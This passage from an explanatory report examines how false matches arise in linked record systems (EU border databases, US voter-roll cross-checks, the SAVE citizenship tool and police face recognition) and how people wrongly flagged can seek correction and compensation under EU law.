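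If Austria did use a SIS alert, either it never added Raof D.'s data or the authorities in Spain failed to act on them. One failure doesn't show how often the rule works. A victim whose details are in the alert may get through a border check after a short conversation, and newspapers wouldn't report that.

### Travellers flagged as overstayers

The EES has led to another kind of mistaken accusation, in which the record belongs to the right person but has the wrong travel dates. Michelle O'Gorman, a British visitor to Portugal, was leaving through Faro airport on 28 March 2026 when border officials told her she had overstayed the limit for British visitors to the Schengen area, which is 90 days in any 180. According to The Spanish Eye's *Brit wrongly banned from the EU due to entry exit system glitch* (2026), which relays her account to the Telegraph, she had counted 61 days and had the passport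 stamps to prove it. She said the officials wouldn't listen and told her she would be banned.

The most likely cause is an earlier exit through a crossing point that was not yet using the EES, as in Grace's invented case. The stamps did not match what the officials saw on the screen, and by her account they believed the screen.

Reports continued after the system became fully operational. In November 2026, Pasola's *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban* described the threat to the British novelist and reported that more and more British travellers were telling the consumer organisation Which? that officials had wrongly accused them of overstaying. The next day, Euronews' *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe* (2026) warned that EES errors could affect thousands of travellers, but nobody has published a count of false overstay records.

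Passport stamps gave O'Gorman evidence that didn't depend on the EES. Travellers whose visits began after the system replaced stamping will need boarding passes, bank statements or phone records instead. They may also need to keep them for a long time, because a missing exit can keep the faulty file in the system for longer. FRA lists a retention period of five years for overstayers and three for other short-term visitors.

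The error is easiest to correct while it is only in the EES, because another country's officials can amend wrong data there. If a country bans the traveller, it can enter an alert in SIS that only it can change or delete. Correcting the exit date in the EES would not remove the alert, so a traveller could prove that she went home on time and still face the kind of repeated questioning that the Mexican man described.

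### Mistakes that nobody reports

O'Gorman reached a newspaper's travel columnist, and Moyes is famous. Most people recorded in these databases have fewer ways to be heard, and many don't know which system holds their data. Official complaints are rare. VIS supervisors counted one request to correct or delete data for 2014, when countries were still introducing the system. FRA attributed the low numbers to lack of awareness, language barriers, cumbersome procedures and a shortage of specialist lawyers. Poland, for example, sent its replies on paper and only to addresses inside the country. Given these obstacles, the low count is poor evidence that VIS had few errors.

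Errors that help a person are even less likely to come to light through complaints. Van Rossem recalls that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, later one of the Boston Marathon bombers, flew out of New York and back in 2012 without triggering an alert, although he was on US watch lists. The records lacked his date of birth, and his surname had been transliterated in different ways. He had no reason to complain about the missed match, and it became public only after the bombing.

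Reported cases can also make errors look more common than they are. Journalists choose striking cases, and FRA's researchers deliberately included some migrants who had had problems with their data. Someone who overstayed can blame a missing exit record, and an asylum seeker who gave a false name can blame a clerk's mistake. The Spanish case is stronger evidence than most because a DNA test settled it.

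FRA also asked countries how many mistaken identities they had recorded in SIS between 2012 and 2014. Germany reported between 100 and 200. Austria, Estonia, Lithuania, Malta and the Netherlands reported between zero and 50, and the other countries gave no figures. Germany has far more people than any of the other five, and it may have kept better records.

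## Linked systems elsewhere whose errors were counted

Germany's figure of 100 to 200 mistaken identities in SIS came without the total number of matches, so it can't be turned into an error rate. Better figures exist for some linked systems in the United States, where researchers or officials checked as many matches on a list as they could against other evidence and counted the wrong ones. The two best-documented lists were of people who seemed to be registered to vote in two states and of registered voters who seemed not to be citizens.

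### One name and birth date, two registrations

Each American state keeps its own voter roll, and people who move to another state often stay registered in the old one. In the Interstate Crosscheck Program, which ProPublica described as led by Kansas's secretary of state, Kris Kobach, states compared their rolls to find these outdated registrations and catch anyone who voted twice. The program's administrators sent each state a list of its registrations that matched one in another member state on first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 they handled more than 45 million records and flagged more than a million.

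Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, asked every participating state for data on these matches, but only Iowa could supply what they needed. Its 2012 list held 100,140 pairs of registrations, and Iowa indicated whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers in each pair agreed. Two different people share their last four digits only about once in 10,000 times, so the digits are a good test of whether both registrations belong to one person.

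In 65% of the pairs, at least one registration had no digits on file, so nobody could apply the test. Of the remaining 34,900 pairs, 8,913 (26%) had different digits and so almost certainly belonged to two different people. In 2014 the share was 30%. A mistyped digit can make one person look like two, so the true shares may be slightly lower.

The researchers then looked up which of the registrations somebody had used to vote in 2012.

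| Registration used to vote in 2012 | Pairs with the same digits | Pairs with different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the one with the earlier date | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the one with the later or an unknown date | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total | 25,987 | 8,913 |

Crosscheck's output was about three-quarters right as a list of people registered twice, but almost entirely wrong as a list of people who voted twice. Both registrations had a vote in 1,483 pairs, and the digits agreed in only seven of those, so 99.5% of the apparent double voters were two people who had each voted once. People who move rarely vote in their old state as well, while two strangers with the same name and birth date will often both vote. Looking only at pairs with two votes therefore removes most of the true matches and keeps many of the false ones.

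In 2013 Crosscheck circulated a figure of 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states. These were registrations with a matching name and birth date, but a reader could easily take the figure for a count of fraud.

### What cancelling the older registration would cost

Indiana passed a law requiring local officials to cancel a voter registration if the name and birth date matched those on a newer registration in another state. Crosscheck's guide for member states recommended cancelling the older registration only if the Social Security digits also agreed and the middle names were consistent.

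Even among the pairs with matching digits, cancelling the older registration would have stopped seven double votes but removed 2,542 registrations that people had used to cast their only vote. Goel and colleagues put the ratio at more than 300 legitimate votes impeded for every double vote prevented. All 2,542 links were correct, since both records belonged to one person, but officials would have cancelled the wrong record.

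The mistake comes from the date field, where some states enter the day a voter first registered and others enter the day the record last changed. Suppose a woman registers in Iowa in 2012, moves to Kansas and votes there in 2014, then returns to Iowa for the 2016 election. If Iowa reactivates her old entry without changing its date, her current registration will look like the abandoned one.

The ratio is uncertain because it rests on only seven double votes. If chance had produced three, the ratio would have been about 850 to one, and with 14 it would have been about 180 to one. The 2014 figures give 224 to one. Goel and colleagues also considered whether double voting might be unusually rare in this group. If it were ten times as common, the rule would still impede about 36 legitimate votes for each double vote it stopped.

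Matching on name and birth date alone, as Indiana's law allowed, would do more damage. In the Iowa data, it would also have cancelled 3,154 registrations that had been used to vote and whose supposed duplicates belonged to someone else. In total, it would have impeded about 5,700 legitimate votes, against the same seven double votes. Some of these voters would have noticed in time and registered again, so not all of the impeded votes would have been lost.

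Kobach's defence was that a single case of voter fraud is too many. Goel and colleagues compare this with a Democratic legislator's argument that one disenfranchised voter is too many, and object that each argument ignores the harm that concerns the other side. Crosscheck did find outdated entries. For about 90% of the pairs with matching digits, cancelling the older registration would not have stopped anyone from voting.

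### Estimating coincidences without opening any files

Most states' public voter files contain no Social Security digits, so Goel and colleagues also developed a way to estimate how many matches are coincidences. They took everyone who voted in 2012 and shared a first name, last name and birth year, and worked out how many of them should share a birthday by chance:

double votes ≈ (pairs with the same birthday − coincidences) ÷ (1 − c)

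Here c is the chance that two different people in the group share a birthday, and the number of coincidences is the number of possible pairs multiplied by c.

Suppose 400 voters born in 1970 are all called Michael Brown. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the chance that any two of them share one (c) is 1 in 365, so about 219 of their 79,800 pairs should match. If the file contains 222 matching pairs, the estimate is about three double votes. But if c is 1 in 360, about 222 pairs should match by chance, and the estimate drops to about zero.

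Small errors in c therefore matter a great deal, and birthdays are not spread evenly. More Americans are born on weekdays than at weekends. Women called June are often born in June, and many called Josefina on 19 March, the name's feast day. An older method ignored most of these patterns, along with changing fashions in first names, and estimated about 200,000 double votes in the same records, roughly ten times the new estimate of 21,724.

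After adjusting for records they had left out, Goel and colleagues estimated that there were about 33,000 double votes among 129 million, or one in 4,000. About 97% of the matching pairs of votes came from two different people. For Iowa and the other Crosscheck states, their method predicted that 0.6% of matching votes were double votes, compared with 0.5% based on Social Security digits.

Even the estimate of one double vote in 4,000 is probably too high, because clerks sometimes record a vote against the wrong name. A television station wrongly reported that Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, had voted in two states in 2004. His records had been matched correctly, but his mother had signed the poll book beside his old registration when she voted in South Carolina, where he grew up. Goel and colleagues checked 47 precincts in Philadelphia and found that 1% of registrations with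 no vote in the paper poll book had one in the electronic file. If the whole country had that error rate, the estimate would fall to about one double vote in 13,000. A rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all the apparent double votes.

### A citizenship check that relied on old records

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program (SAVE) began as a way to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs it. Election offices made little use of SAVE at first, because a search needed the voter's immigration number, which registration forms don't ask for. Officials also had to pay for searches and run them one at a time.

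In March 2025, President Trump ordered the department to give states free access to federal citizenship data. USCIS had 30 days to rebuild SAVE. A senior official later said his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks, according to an investigation of the launch by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica. States can now upload a list of voters with their names, birth dates and all or part of their Social Security numbers.

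According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025), SAVE then sends the details to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether the number, name and birth date match its records and returns a citizenship code, such as "U.S. Citizen" or "Legal alien, eligible to work". If the code indicates that the voter isn't a citizen, SAVE searches other databases for newer information.

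Suppose a nurse moves to Texas in 2008 and gets a Social Security number on a work permit. She becomes a citizen in 2016 and registers to vote. Unless somebody has updated her Social Security record, it still lists her as a foreign worker. The Department of Homeland Security has proof of her citizenship on file, but SAVE needs her immigration number to search for it and can't always find that number. When it can't, SAVE relies on the outdated Social Security record and reports her as a possible noncitizen.

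The error here combines outdated data with a missed match to the newer record. The link is not a false match, since the Social Security record is hers. An audit that checked only whether the linked records described the same woman would pass this link, so auditors also need to check whether the information about her is still true.

### Texas: 2,724 voters to investigate

Texas ran its roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE, and in October 2025 it announced that 2,724 of them might be noncitizens. The state sent the names to counties and told them to investigate, ask for proof where they couldn't confirm citizenship, and remove anyone who didn't reply. Early voting in state and local elections was under way, and counties had little guidance. Some clerks waited, others sent letters immediately, and some refused to remove people who hadn't replied.

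The state government already had better evidence. The Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, asks for proof of citizenship when licence applicants register to vote. Clerks who checked with the department quickly cleared three of nine flagged voters in Potter County and 11 of 97 in Travis County. The secretary of state's office hadn't made this check before sending out the names. Its spokesperson explained that the office isn't an investigative agency.

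By February 2026 The Texas Tribune had collected results from 97 counties, where more than 5% of the flagged voters had turned out to be citizens. In September the state reported that a manual review with the Department of Public Safety had confirmed 578 of the 2,724 flagged voters as citizens, according to a press release quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). The known error rate rose to 21%, four times the earlier figure for the same list, because people had checked more of the names.

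The 21% figure is a minimum. Contreras (2026) reported in *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* that Texas referred 117 people for investigation related to noncitizen voting. That leaves about 2,000 voters who neither proved their citizenship nor became suspects. Some are probably noncitizens who registered but never voted, and others are probably citizens who didn't open the letter or couldn't find their papers.

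The error rate in Denton County depends heavily on the denominator. SAVE flagged 84 voters there, and 12 proved that they were citizens, an error rate of 14%. But the county had settled only 26 cases, and among those the error rate was 46%. In the other 14 settled cases, the voters had marked on their registration forms that they weren't citizens, and staff had registered them anyway. The 46% figure may be too high, because citizens had the strongest reason to reply.

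Those 14 registrations are also evidence in SAVE's favour. The voters had answered honestly, but the county had made a mistake that nobody noticed until the databases were compared.

Texas could clear 506 of the 578 confirmed citizens because the federal government had since added passport records to SAVE. If the state had waited for those records, its list would have had about 2,200 names, including 72 (3%) now known to be citizens. Linking another database removed most of the known errors because those errors came from missing information.

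Texas's election chief, Jane Nelson, wrote to federal officials in April 2026 to make sure they were using the most accurate data, according to *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool* (Contreras, 2026). In late July, nine months after the state announced its list, her office first told counties to immediately reinstate any voters they had removed who had already shown proof of citizenship to the Department of Public Safety, according to *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (Contreras, 2026).

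### Missouri: barred first, checked later

Missouri looked up only about 6,000 voters in SAVE, all of whom it already had some reason to suspect. In November 2025 it sent counties the names SAVE had flagged and told officials to block those people from voting while the state checked them. The Texas Tribune obtained lists with a total of more than 1,200 names for seven of the ten most populous counties.

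The clerks soon recognised neighbours and colleagues on their lists. In Boone County, one of the clerk's staff had helped the second person on the list register at his naturalisation ceremony. About 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state house, saying there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls. The election board in the city of St. Louis followed its lawyer's advice and changed nobody's status.

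In January 2026 the state sent out shorter lists and told counties to restore the people it had flagged by mistake. The list for St. Louis County fell from 691 people to 133, and the list for Boone County fell from 74 to 33.

These shares are far higher than the one in Texas, and the way Missouri chose its 6,000 voters may be part of the reason. If the state chose them using old records of immigration status, it would have included many people who had since become citizens, and whose Social Security records are also likely to be out of date. Agreement between the two sources would then not be independent evidence that a voter was a noncitizen. A USCIS official also told Missouri that the department had gained access to passport data between the first search and a later one.

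Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said that no system is completely accurate and that his office was working to get it right. Asked whether barring voters before verifying the results had been a problem, he called that a "good point". The January correction restored only the people flagged in error. The state had already told counties to suspend the people still on the lists, who would have to prove their citizenship. It planned to send them letters once it finished its review and give them 90 days to reply.

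### A screen or a verdict

On 7 December 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published a study of four jurisdictions with detailed data. SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked as possible noncitizens, and 22% of those flagged were citizens, a share the centre thinks is probably too low, according to Stella's *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens*. The centre concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the only check of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen, as Nissenbaum (2026) reported in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*.

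A state with 10 million voters should expect about 1,800 of them to be flagged, including at least 400 citizens. At an hour per name, one person could check them all in about a year, so a state has little excuse for letting a flag take effect before somebody has looked at the file.

When an official enters a single case and SAVE can't confirm the person's status, it explains how to ask USCIS staff to search electronic and paper files manually. The Department of Homeland Security says that agencies using the bulk upload get no such instructions. They are told to resubmit with more information only when the process returns no response. Agencies also skipped the manual search under the old system, often enough that a 2017 GAO audit, *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits*, tabulated how frequently they did so.

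Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, acknowledged that the system can't always find the latest information on people born abroad. He defended the launch as planned and tested, and said states must decide what to do with the results. But he has also said that voters flagged by SAVE are referred for possible criminal investigation, so a flag can have consequences before a state has decided anything.

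By February 2026, 27 states had agreed to use SAVE, while others worried about accuracy, privacy and immigration enforcement. By March the system had flagged more than 25,000 names on voter rolls, according to The Washington Times (2026). A Supreme Court decision later in the year gave states access to it, but election experts expected little effect before the November elections, as News From The States (2026) reported in *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near*.

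The published figures cover only people whom SAVE flagged. Measuring how often it wrongly identifies noncitizens as citizens would require a sample of the millions of people it didn't flag.

### When the second check depends on the first

Clerks could overturn SAVE's results because they had separate evidence, such as a naturalisation certificate or a passport. When police use face recognition, the second check sometimes depends on the first. Software compares an image from a crime scene with a large collection of photographs, which may come from arrests, driving licences or the internet, and returns the people who look most like the person in the image. An investigator may then show a witness a set of photographs that includes one of these people.

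The software picked this person because he looks like the robber, so the witness's choice is not independent confirmation. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the software has found the robber. A witness shown six photographs would pick the real robber 80% of the time. If the suspect is an innocent man chosen for some unrelated reason, a witness who guesses would pick him one time in six. Being picked then raises the chance that he is the robber from 20% to about 55%.

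If he is in the line-up because his face resembles the one on the video, the witness might pick him 60% of the time even if he is innocent. Being picked then raises the chance that he is guilty to only 25%. The investigator sees a positive identification in both cases and may well treat them as equally strong.

Officers can weaken the check further with suggestive remarks, which in some cases have prompted witnesses to confirm the software's result, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. If a remark would lead the witness to choose the photograph no matter who was in it, the choice adds no evidence.

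By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false face matches, most of them of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit and needed two years to clear his name. The search had used a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police had no other evidence to support the match. Porcha Woodruff was held for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills.

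In the last two cases, a visible pregnancy or the person's whereabouts on the day could have exposed the mistake. Such facts are useful because they are unrelated to the face, so a lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to share them. The Federation of American Scientists also warns against relying on a person to review the software's results, because the software's mistakes tend to come from difficult images that people also get wrong.

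Nine is a minimum, since a wrongful arrest is counted only if somebody establishes what went wrong and makes it public. It doesn't give an error rate either. New York's police made 2,878 arrests following face searches in their first five years of using the technology, but that total covers one city and doesn't show how many of those arrested were guilty. The searches have also helped police. Officers in New Delhi used them to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and in 2023 the FBI worked with a child-protection centre to identify or arrest 68 trafficking suspects.

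### Where the errors came from

| Case | Fields compared | Evidence that exposed the errors | Known share wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscheck, Iowa, 2012 | First name, last name, birth date | Last four Social Security digits, in a university study | 26% of the 34,900 pairs that could be tested | 65,240 pairs lacked the digits needed to test them |
| SAVE, Texas | Name, birth date, Social Security number | Passports and licence records | At least 21% of 2,724 | Order to reinstate voters after nine months |
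| SAVE, St. Louis County | Name, birth date, Social Security number | Revised results after local clerks objected | 81% of 691 | Voting status restored after about two months |
| Police face searches | Facial images | Evidence in individual criminal cases | Unknown; at least nine wrongful arrests | Release after 11 hours to 17 months |

Most of Crosscheck's false links arose because it matched records by name and birth date, which can't distinguish the people in a pool of 45 million records. More careful typing wouldn't have prevented them. The last four digits of Social Security numbers would have separated nearly all of the false pairs, but many states hadn't collected them. The EU's detector should be less prone to this error where both databases hold fingerprints, and more prone to it where an official has only names and documents to compare.

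SAVE compared a much better field and still got a fifth or more of its flags wrong, because the Social Security Administration collected citizenship data to issue numbers and did not need to track every later change. Similarly, Crosscheck's registration dates were accurate for each state's own purposes but misled officials who used them to decide which of two registrations was out of date. Texas had already met this problem in 2019, when it abandoned a search for noncitizens based on its own state data after the method wrongly identified thousands of citizens, many of them naturalised.

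Neither kind of error has to hurt anyone if an official checks the match before acting on it. Missouri suspended people's right to vote before looking for proof. Some Texas counties demanded documents that another state office already held. Police arrested Gatlin on a match that nothing else supported. In all three cases, an available check would have caught the mistake and cost much less than the correction did.

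Most of the people who found these errors worked outside the offices that had linked the systems. University researchers tested Crosscheck's matches, county clerks recognised the citizens on Missouri's lists, and reporters gathered the first counts for Texas. Sofia Minotti, an Argentine-born citizen in Denton County, had to prove her citizenship to her county although the mistake was in a federal system. The county could keep her on its roll but could not correct the record that had led SAVE to flag her.

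## Who must answer for a wrong link

Sofia Minotti's case involved one county and the federal government. In the EU, the offices behind one wrong link may be in four or five countries, each with its own courts. When many officials each contribute to a harmful result, it can be hard to find one who is clearly to blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, a name the American philosopher Dennis Thompson gave it in a 1980 article about government.

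Suppose the consulate that swapped Samia's and Rim's fingerprints was Italian, and Austria entered the alert after Rim overstayed her visa there. A Belgian police officer stopped Samia. Later a Dutch asylum official marked the link between her asylum record and Rim's visa file red, which treats her as someone using a false identity. Each party has a defence. The Italian clerk misfiled some prints but accused nobody. The Austrian office took the prints from an official visa file. The Belgian officer acted on a valid alert, and the Dutch official saw the same fingerprints under two names. eu-LISA's software compared the prints correctly, under rules on similar identities that the European Commission wrote.

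Accountability can fail because nobody is responsible, either because the law gives no one the relevant duty or because everyone fulfilled theirs. It can also fail because somebody is responsible but nobody can trace the error to them. Samia gets no answer either way, but a missing duty calls for a new rule, while an untraceable error calls for better records. Her problem is mostly that the error is hard to trace. Italy's visa authorities are responsible for the accuracy of their files, but it is difficult to connect the Dutch decision to the Italian consulate.

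### What each office answers for

Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles the data on a controller's behalf. Regulation 2019/817 (EUR-Lex) assigns these roles for each linking component, and its companion regulation for police, asylum and criminal records (EUR-Lex, consolidated version, 2023) assigns them in the same way.

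| Body | Part in Samia's case | Duties | Who pays if it broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian visa authority | Filed the prints under the wrong names | Controller of the visa data it enters, including the copies in the shared components | Italy |
| Austrian authority | Put Samia's prints in Rim's alert | Controller of the alert's biometric templates | Austria |
| Dutch asylum office | Marked the link red | Controller of the link; must inform Samia | Netherlands |
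| Belgian police | Stopped Samia | Must log its searches | Belgium |
| eu-LISA | Runs the software | Processor; checks data quality automatically and keeps logs, but may not see the personal data | eu-LISA |
| Frontex | None here, but its unit will settle most links in the first year | Controller of what the unit does | Frontex |
| European Commission | Wrote the rules on similar identities | Evaluates countries' data quality every year, and later the whole framework | The liability article doesn't mention it |

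The last row shows a gap in responsibility. If a similarity rule were too loose and produced thousands of wrong white links, every national authority could show that it had followed the rule. The EU treaties allow claims against EU institutions, but the EU Court of Justice requires a sufficiently serious breach of a legal rule that protects individuals. A badly set similarity threshold might not meet that test.

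White links that the software creates leave another gap in responsibility, because no official has verified them. For corrections, the legislators closed this gap by giving the duty to whichever country receives the request. It is less clear who controls such a link before anyone complains.

A similar default partly answers the Czech delegation's question about who would be responsible if Frontex got a check wrong. A country that receives a complaint about a link made by the Frontex unit must contact the unit within seven days to ask for its opinion, and the unit has 30 days to reply. The country then decides whether to correct the link, even though the unit made it. A claim for damages would go to Frontex.

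### Notice, or lawful silence

Travellers first hear about the linked databases from a notice they receive when an authority collects their data. FRA wanted the notice to state the purposes, the recipients, the storage period, police access and the right to complain. It also wanted the notice to be in language the person understands, with a version suited to children. The legislators adopted these last two requirements and left the rest to general data protection law, which already covers most of it.

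FRA also pointed out that the draft's list of people to inform left out irregular migrants in Eurodac and people with SIS alerts. The adopted list in Regulation 2019/817 still covers only EES, VIS and ETIAS, and the companion regulation has no list for Eurodac, so both groups depend on a general duty to inform.

Even with a perfect notice at the visa counter, Samia learns only that the databases are linked. The notice she needs comes with the red link, when the Dutch office must inform her in writing, on a standard form, of "multiple unlawful identity data". It must also give her a number for retrieving the linked records, a reference to the responsible authority and the address of a web portal. In comments on the draft forms, EDPS (2021) lists the same three items for people whose white link was set by an official.

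The office may lawfully withhold notice, however, when this is necessary to protect security or public order, prevent crime or avoid jeopardising a national investigation. The SIS rules can also restrict what it tells her. FRA wanted "public order" removed, because it went beyond the SIS drafts, and wanted authorities to notify people once an investigation was no longer at risk. The legislators kept the phrase and required no later notice. They also applied the same limits to notices about white links, which the draft had subjected only to the SIS restrictions.

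FRA based its request on a Court of Justice ruling that police must notify people affected by certain security measures as soon as doing so no longer endangers the investigation. A court might read that duty into the 2019 regulations too. But someone would have to bring a case, and the people with the strongest claims don't know about them.

Nobody has to notify anyone when the software sets a white link. It would merge the files of the twins Amina and Amira, and neither would be told. Notices that the law does require may also fail to arrive, because the Frontex unit will be working through old records of people who may have moved or left Europe.

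### Finding the right office

The web portal is for people who have received a red-link notice. Samia enters the authority's reference, and the portal gives her the Dutch office's contact details and a template e-mail. Without the notice, she has no reference to enter, but she can still apply to the competent authority of any participating country. Biometric Update reported that eu-LISA pointed to this right when critics raised the problem. If she asks a Belgian office for a correction, it must contact the Dutch one within seven days.

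FRA had proposed a single EU mechanism for submitting and tracking requests. It would forward each request to the responsible authority, log each step and let the person download the reply. People without internet access would have another way to submit a request. FRA proposed this because the matching service and the repository would record which database an item came from but not which country. An official who opened Rim's file would see that it came from VIS but would still have to find out that the consulate was Italian.

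The legislators chose the portal instead. The stored record of a link lists the authority that verified it and the databases involved, so Samia can trace the link to the Dutch office but no further.

Published lists of authorities may not help much in finding who must answer for a wrong link. Vavoula (2020) notes in *Interoperability of EU Information Systems* that each country designates the authorities that may use each database, without EU approval. Austria had listed "border control authorities" and "law enforcement authorities" without naming specific bodies. Bulgaria had given its national security agency access to Eurodac, although the law bars intelligence services from using it.

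Vavoula also explains why so few people use their data rights. People who want a visa or asylum can't refuse to give their data, and an asylum seeker has more urgent things to fight for than the accuracy of a file. She expects linking to make this worse, because people will find it harder to foresee who will use their data. The portal seems to her a fallback for people who were not properly informed.

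### Access and correction

Samia's request must contain enough information to identify her. If she asks only to see the link, the duty to forward requests doesn't apply. FRA wanted the duty to cover access too, but the legislators limited it to correction and deletion. The office may also withhold data. If it believes that Rim's record is Samia's, it may cite an investigation. If it suspects that the record belongs to someone else, it has to protect that person's privacy. Either way, Samia might not see the information that would show her what went wrong.

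The country that receives a correction request must reply within 45 days, and the country that verified the link has 30 days to check it. Each can take 15 more days in a complex case. FRA had asked for wording to press authorities to answer sooner, and the legislators added "without undue delay". They also accepted its requests that the authorities tell the person how the case will proceed and confirm any correction in writing. Even so, a correction can take 60 days, while a border guard should settle a yellow link within 12 hours.

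Officers can see the red link while Samia waits. The regulations refer to her right to restrict the use of disputed data, but they describe no marker that would show an officer in another country that the link is disputed.

A larger obstacle is that this procedure corrects only what the detector stores. FRA warned that a wrong link would typically come from errors in the underlying data, and asked the legislators to extend the procedure to the repository, but they didn't. Samia therefore needs corrections from several offices.

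| What is wrong | Who can change it | Under which rules |
|---|---|---|
| The red link | The Dutch office, or another authority with evidence that the link is wrong | The 2019 regulations |
| The prints in both visa files | Italy | VIS rules |
| The prints in Rim's alert | Austria | SIS rules |
| Police reports and decisions that relied on the link | The office that wrote each one | General data protection law and national law |

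The order of the corrections matters. A country that amends data in the detector must run the comparison again. If the Dutch office removes the red link first, the software will find the same fingerprints under two names and replace it with a yellow link. If Italy corrects the visa files first, Rim's alert will still contain Samia's prints, so the software will connect the alert to Samia's corrected file. The contradiction disappears only once both Italy and Austria have corrected their records.

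News of a mistake also spreads faster than news of its correction. The detector automatically sends notices about new red links, but the regulations don't require a notice when somebody removes one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, partly fills this gap by requiring a controller that corrects data to tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

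Countries may not agree on who the recipients are. EDPB (2025), the European Data Protection Board's minutes of a March 2025 meeting, records that some national laws define "recipient" differently. The participants passed the question to a working group on ETIAS. If the question stays open, one office could tell fewer people about a correction than another office would in the same situation.

### When the office refuses

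If the Dutch office thinks the link is right, it must send Samia a written decision that gives its reasons and explains how to challenge the decision. This is a safeguard because the detector doesn't store an explanation, so the office has to produce one. The office must also keep a written record of the request and make it available to the data protection authority. Samia can then complain to that authority or go to court.

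A Dutch court can review a Dutch decision, but it may be of little help with an Austrian alert. In *Misuse of the Schengen Information system by Council of Europe member States*, a report for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, Altunyaldiz (2022) reports that national courts may be reluctant to order another country to correct or delete SIS data, and may lack the power to enforce such an order. The law allows people to sue over an alert in any member country, so the weakness is in enforcement, not in the assignment of duties. Altunyaldiz leaves for further research how often courts have given such orders and whether the other country obeyed.

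A person who can sue in the country that entered the alert has a better chance. Poland entered a national-security alert on Lyudmyla Kozlovska, a Ukrainian who ran a foundation and lived in Poland with her Polish husband, and Belgium refused her entry in August 2018. In April 2019 an administrative court in Warsaw found too little evidence for the alert and overturned the decisions of the Polish foreigners' office. Her name is no longer in SIS. But she knew that Poland had entered the alert, and she had lived there.

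The Court of Justice has also placed duties on the country that acts on an alert. In 2006 it ruled against Spain, which had refused visas and entry to the non-EU spouses of EU citizens solely because Germany had entered alerts on them. Spain should have checked whether the spouses posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. An officer therefore can't always justify a refusal by pointing to another country's alert. But the ruling relied on the free-movement rights of EU citizens' families, which Samia doesn't have.

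The Netherlands refused visas to two people because other EU countries objected. In 2020 the Court held that the refusing country must name the objecting country, give the specific ground for the refusal, and say which authority the applicant can contact there. It also held that the refusing country's courts can't judge whether the objection was sound, so applicants have to challenge it in the country that objected.

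Altunyaldiz wants similar information in every refusal that rests on a SIS alert, including the essence of the reasons for the alert. The draft resolution in his report also calls for effective remedies, monitoring of how data in one system affects decisions in another, and an ombudsperson to examine alerts and refusals. The report is mainly about countries that enter alerts for political reasons, and the assembly's resolutions don't bind the EU. Still, an ombudsperson with access to several countries' files would suit Samia's problem well, because she needs somebody to follow the error across borders more than she needs another right to complain.

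### Compensation

The Commission's draft had no rule on compensation. FRA asked for one, along with an explicit right to an effective remedy. The legislators added a liability article but left remedies to general data protection law. A person can now claim compensation for financial or other harm from the country or agency whose unlawful act caused it. The country or agency escapes liability, wholly or in part, if it proves that it wasn't responsible for the event that caused the harm.

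This helps Samia once she has found the right defendant, because the defendant then has to prove its innocence, but finding the right one is hard. Belgium would blame the alert, and the Netherlands would blame the matching fingerprints. Italy broke the rules most plainly, since its files were wrong, but it could argue that the Austrian alert or the Dutch decision caused the harm. A claim against a country also follows that country's law, so suing all four would involve four legal systems.

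The GDPR may offer a way round this. If several controllers took part in the same processing and share responsibility for the harm, each is liable for all of it, and the one that pays can recover money from the others. Samia could then sue the Netherlands alone. A court would first have to accept that a visa file, a police alert and an asylum decision were part of the same processing, and that the Dutch office was at least partly at fault. The countries could also argue that separate rules for police data apply to the alert.

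She would need evidence too, and the detector's logs are deleted after a year unless they are needed for a monitoring procedure that has already begun. The logs may be used only for data protection monitoring and security, so a prompt complaint to a data protection authority should preserve them, while a lawsuit alone might not. The audit findings on administrator accounts in SIS are another reason to secure evidence early.

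A person with a valid complaint may have to get through six steps: notice, finding the office, access, correction, appeal and compensation. If, hypothetically, four in five of those who reached each step got past it, only about 26% would complete all six. Many won't need to go that far, but statistics on the later steps leave out everyone who fails at the first.

### The dispute over purpose

Vavoula and Blasi Casagran (2021), in *Fundamental Rights Implications of Interconnecting Migration and Policing Databases in the EU*, see a problem even where every record is correct. EU law allows authorities to use personal data only for specified purposes or compatible ones. Eurodac was built to manage asylum claims, but the multiple-identity detector will use its fingerprints to look for identity fraud. Vavoula thinks this leaves very little of the purpose rule.

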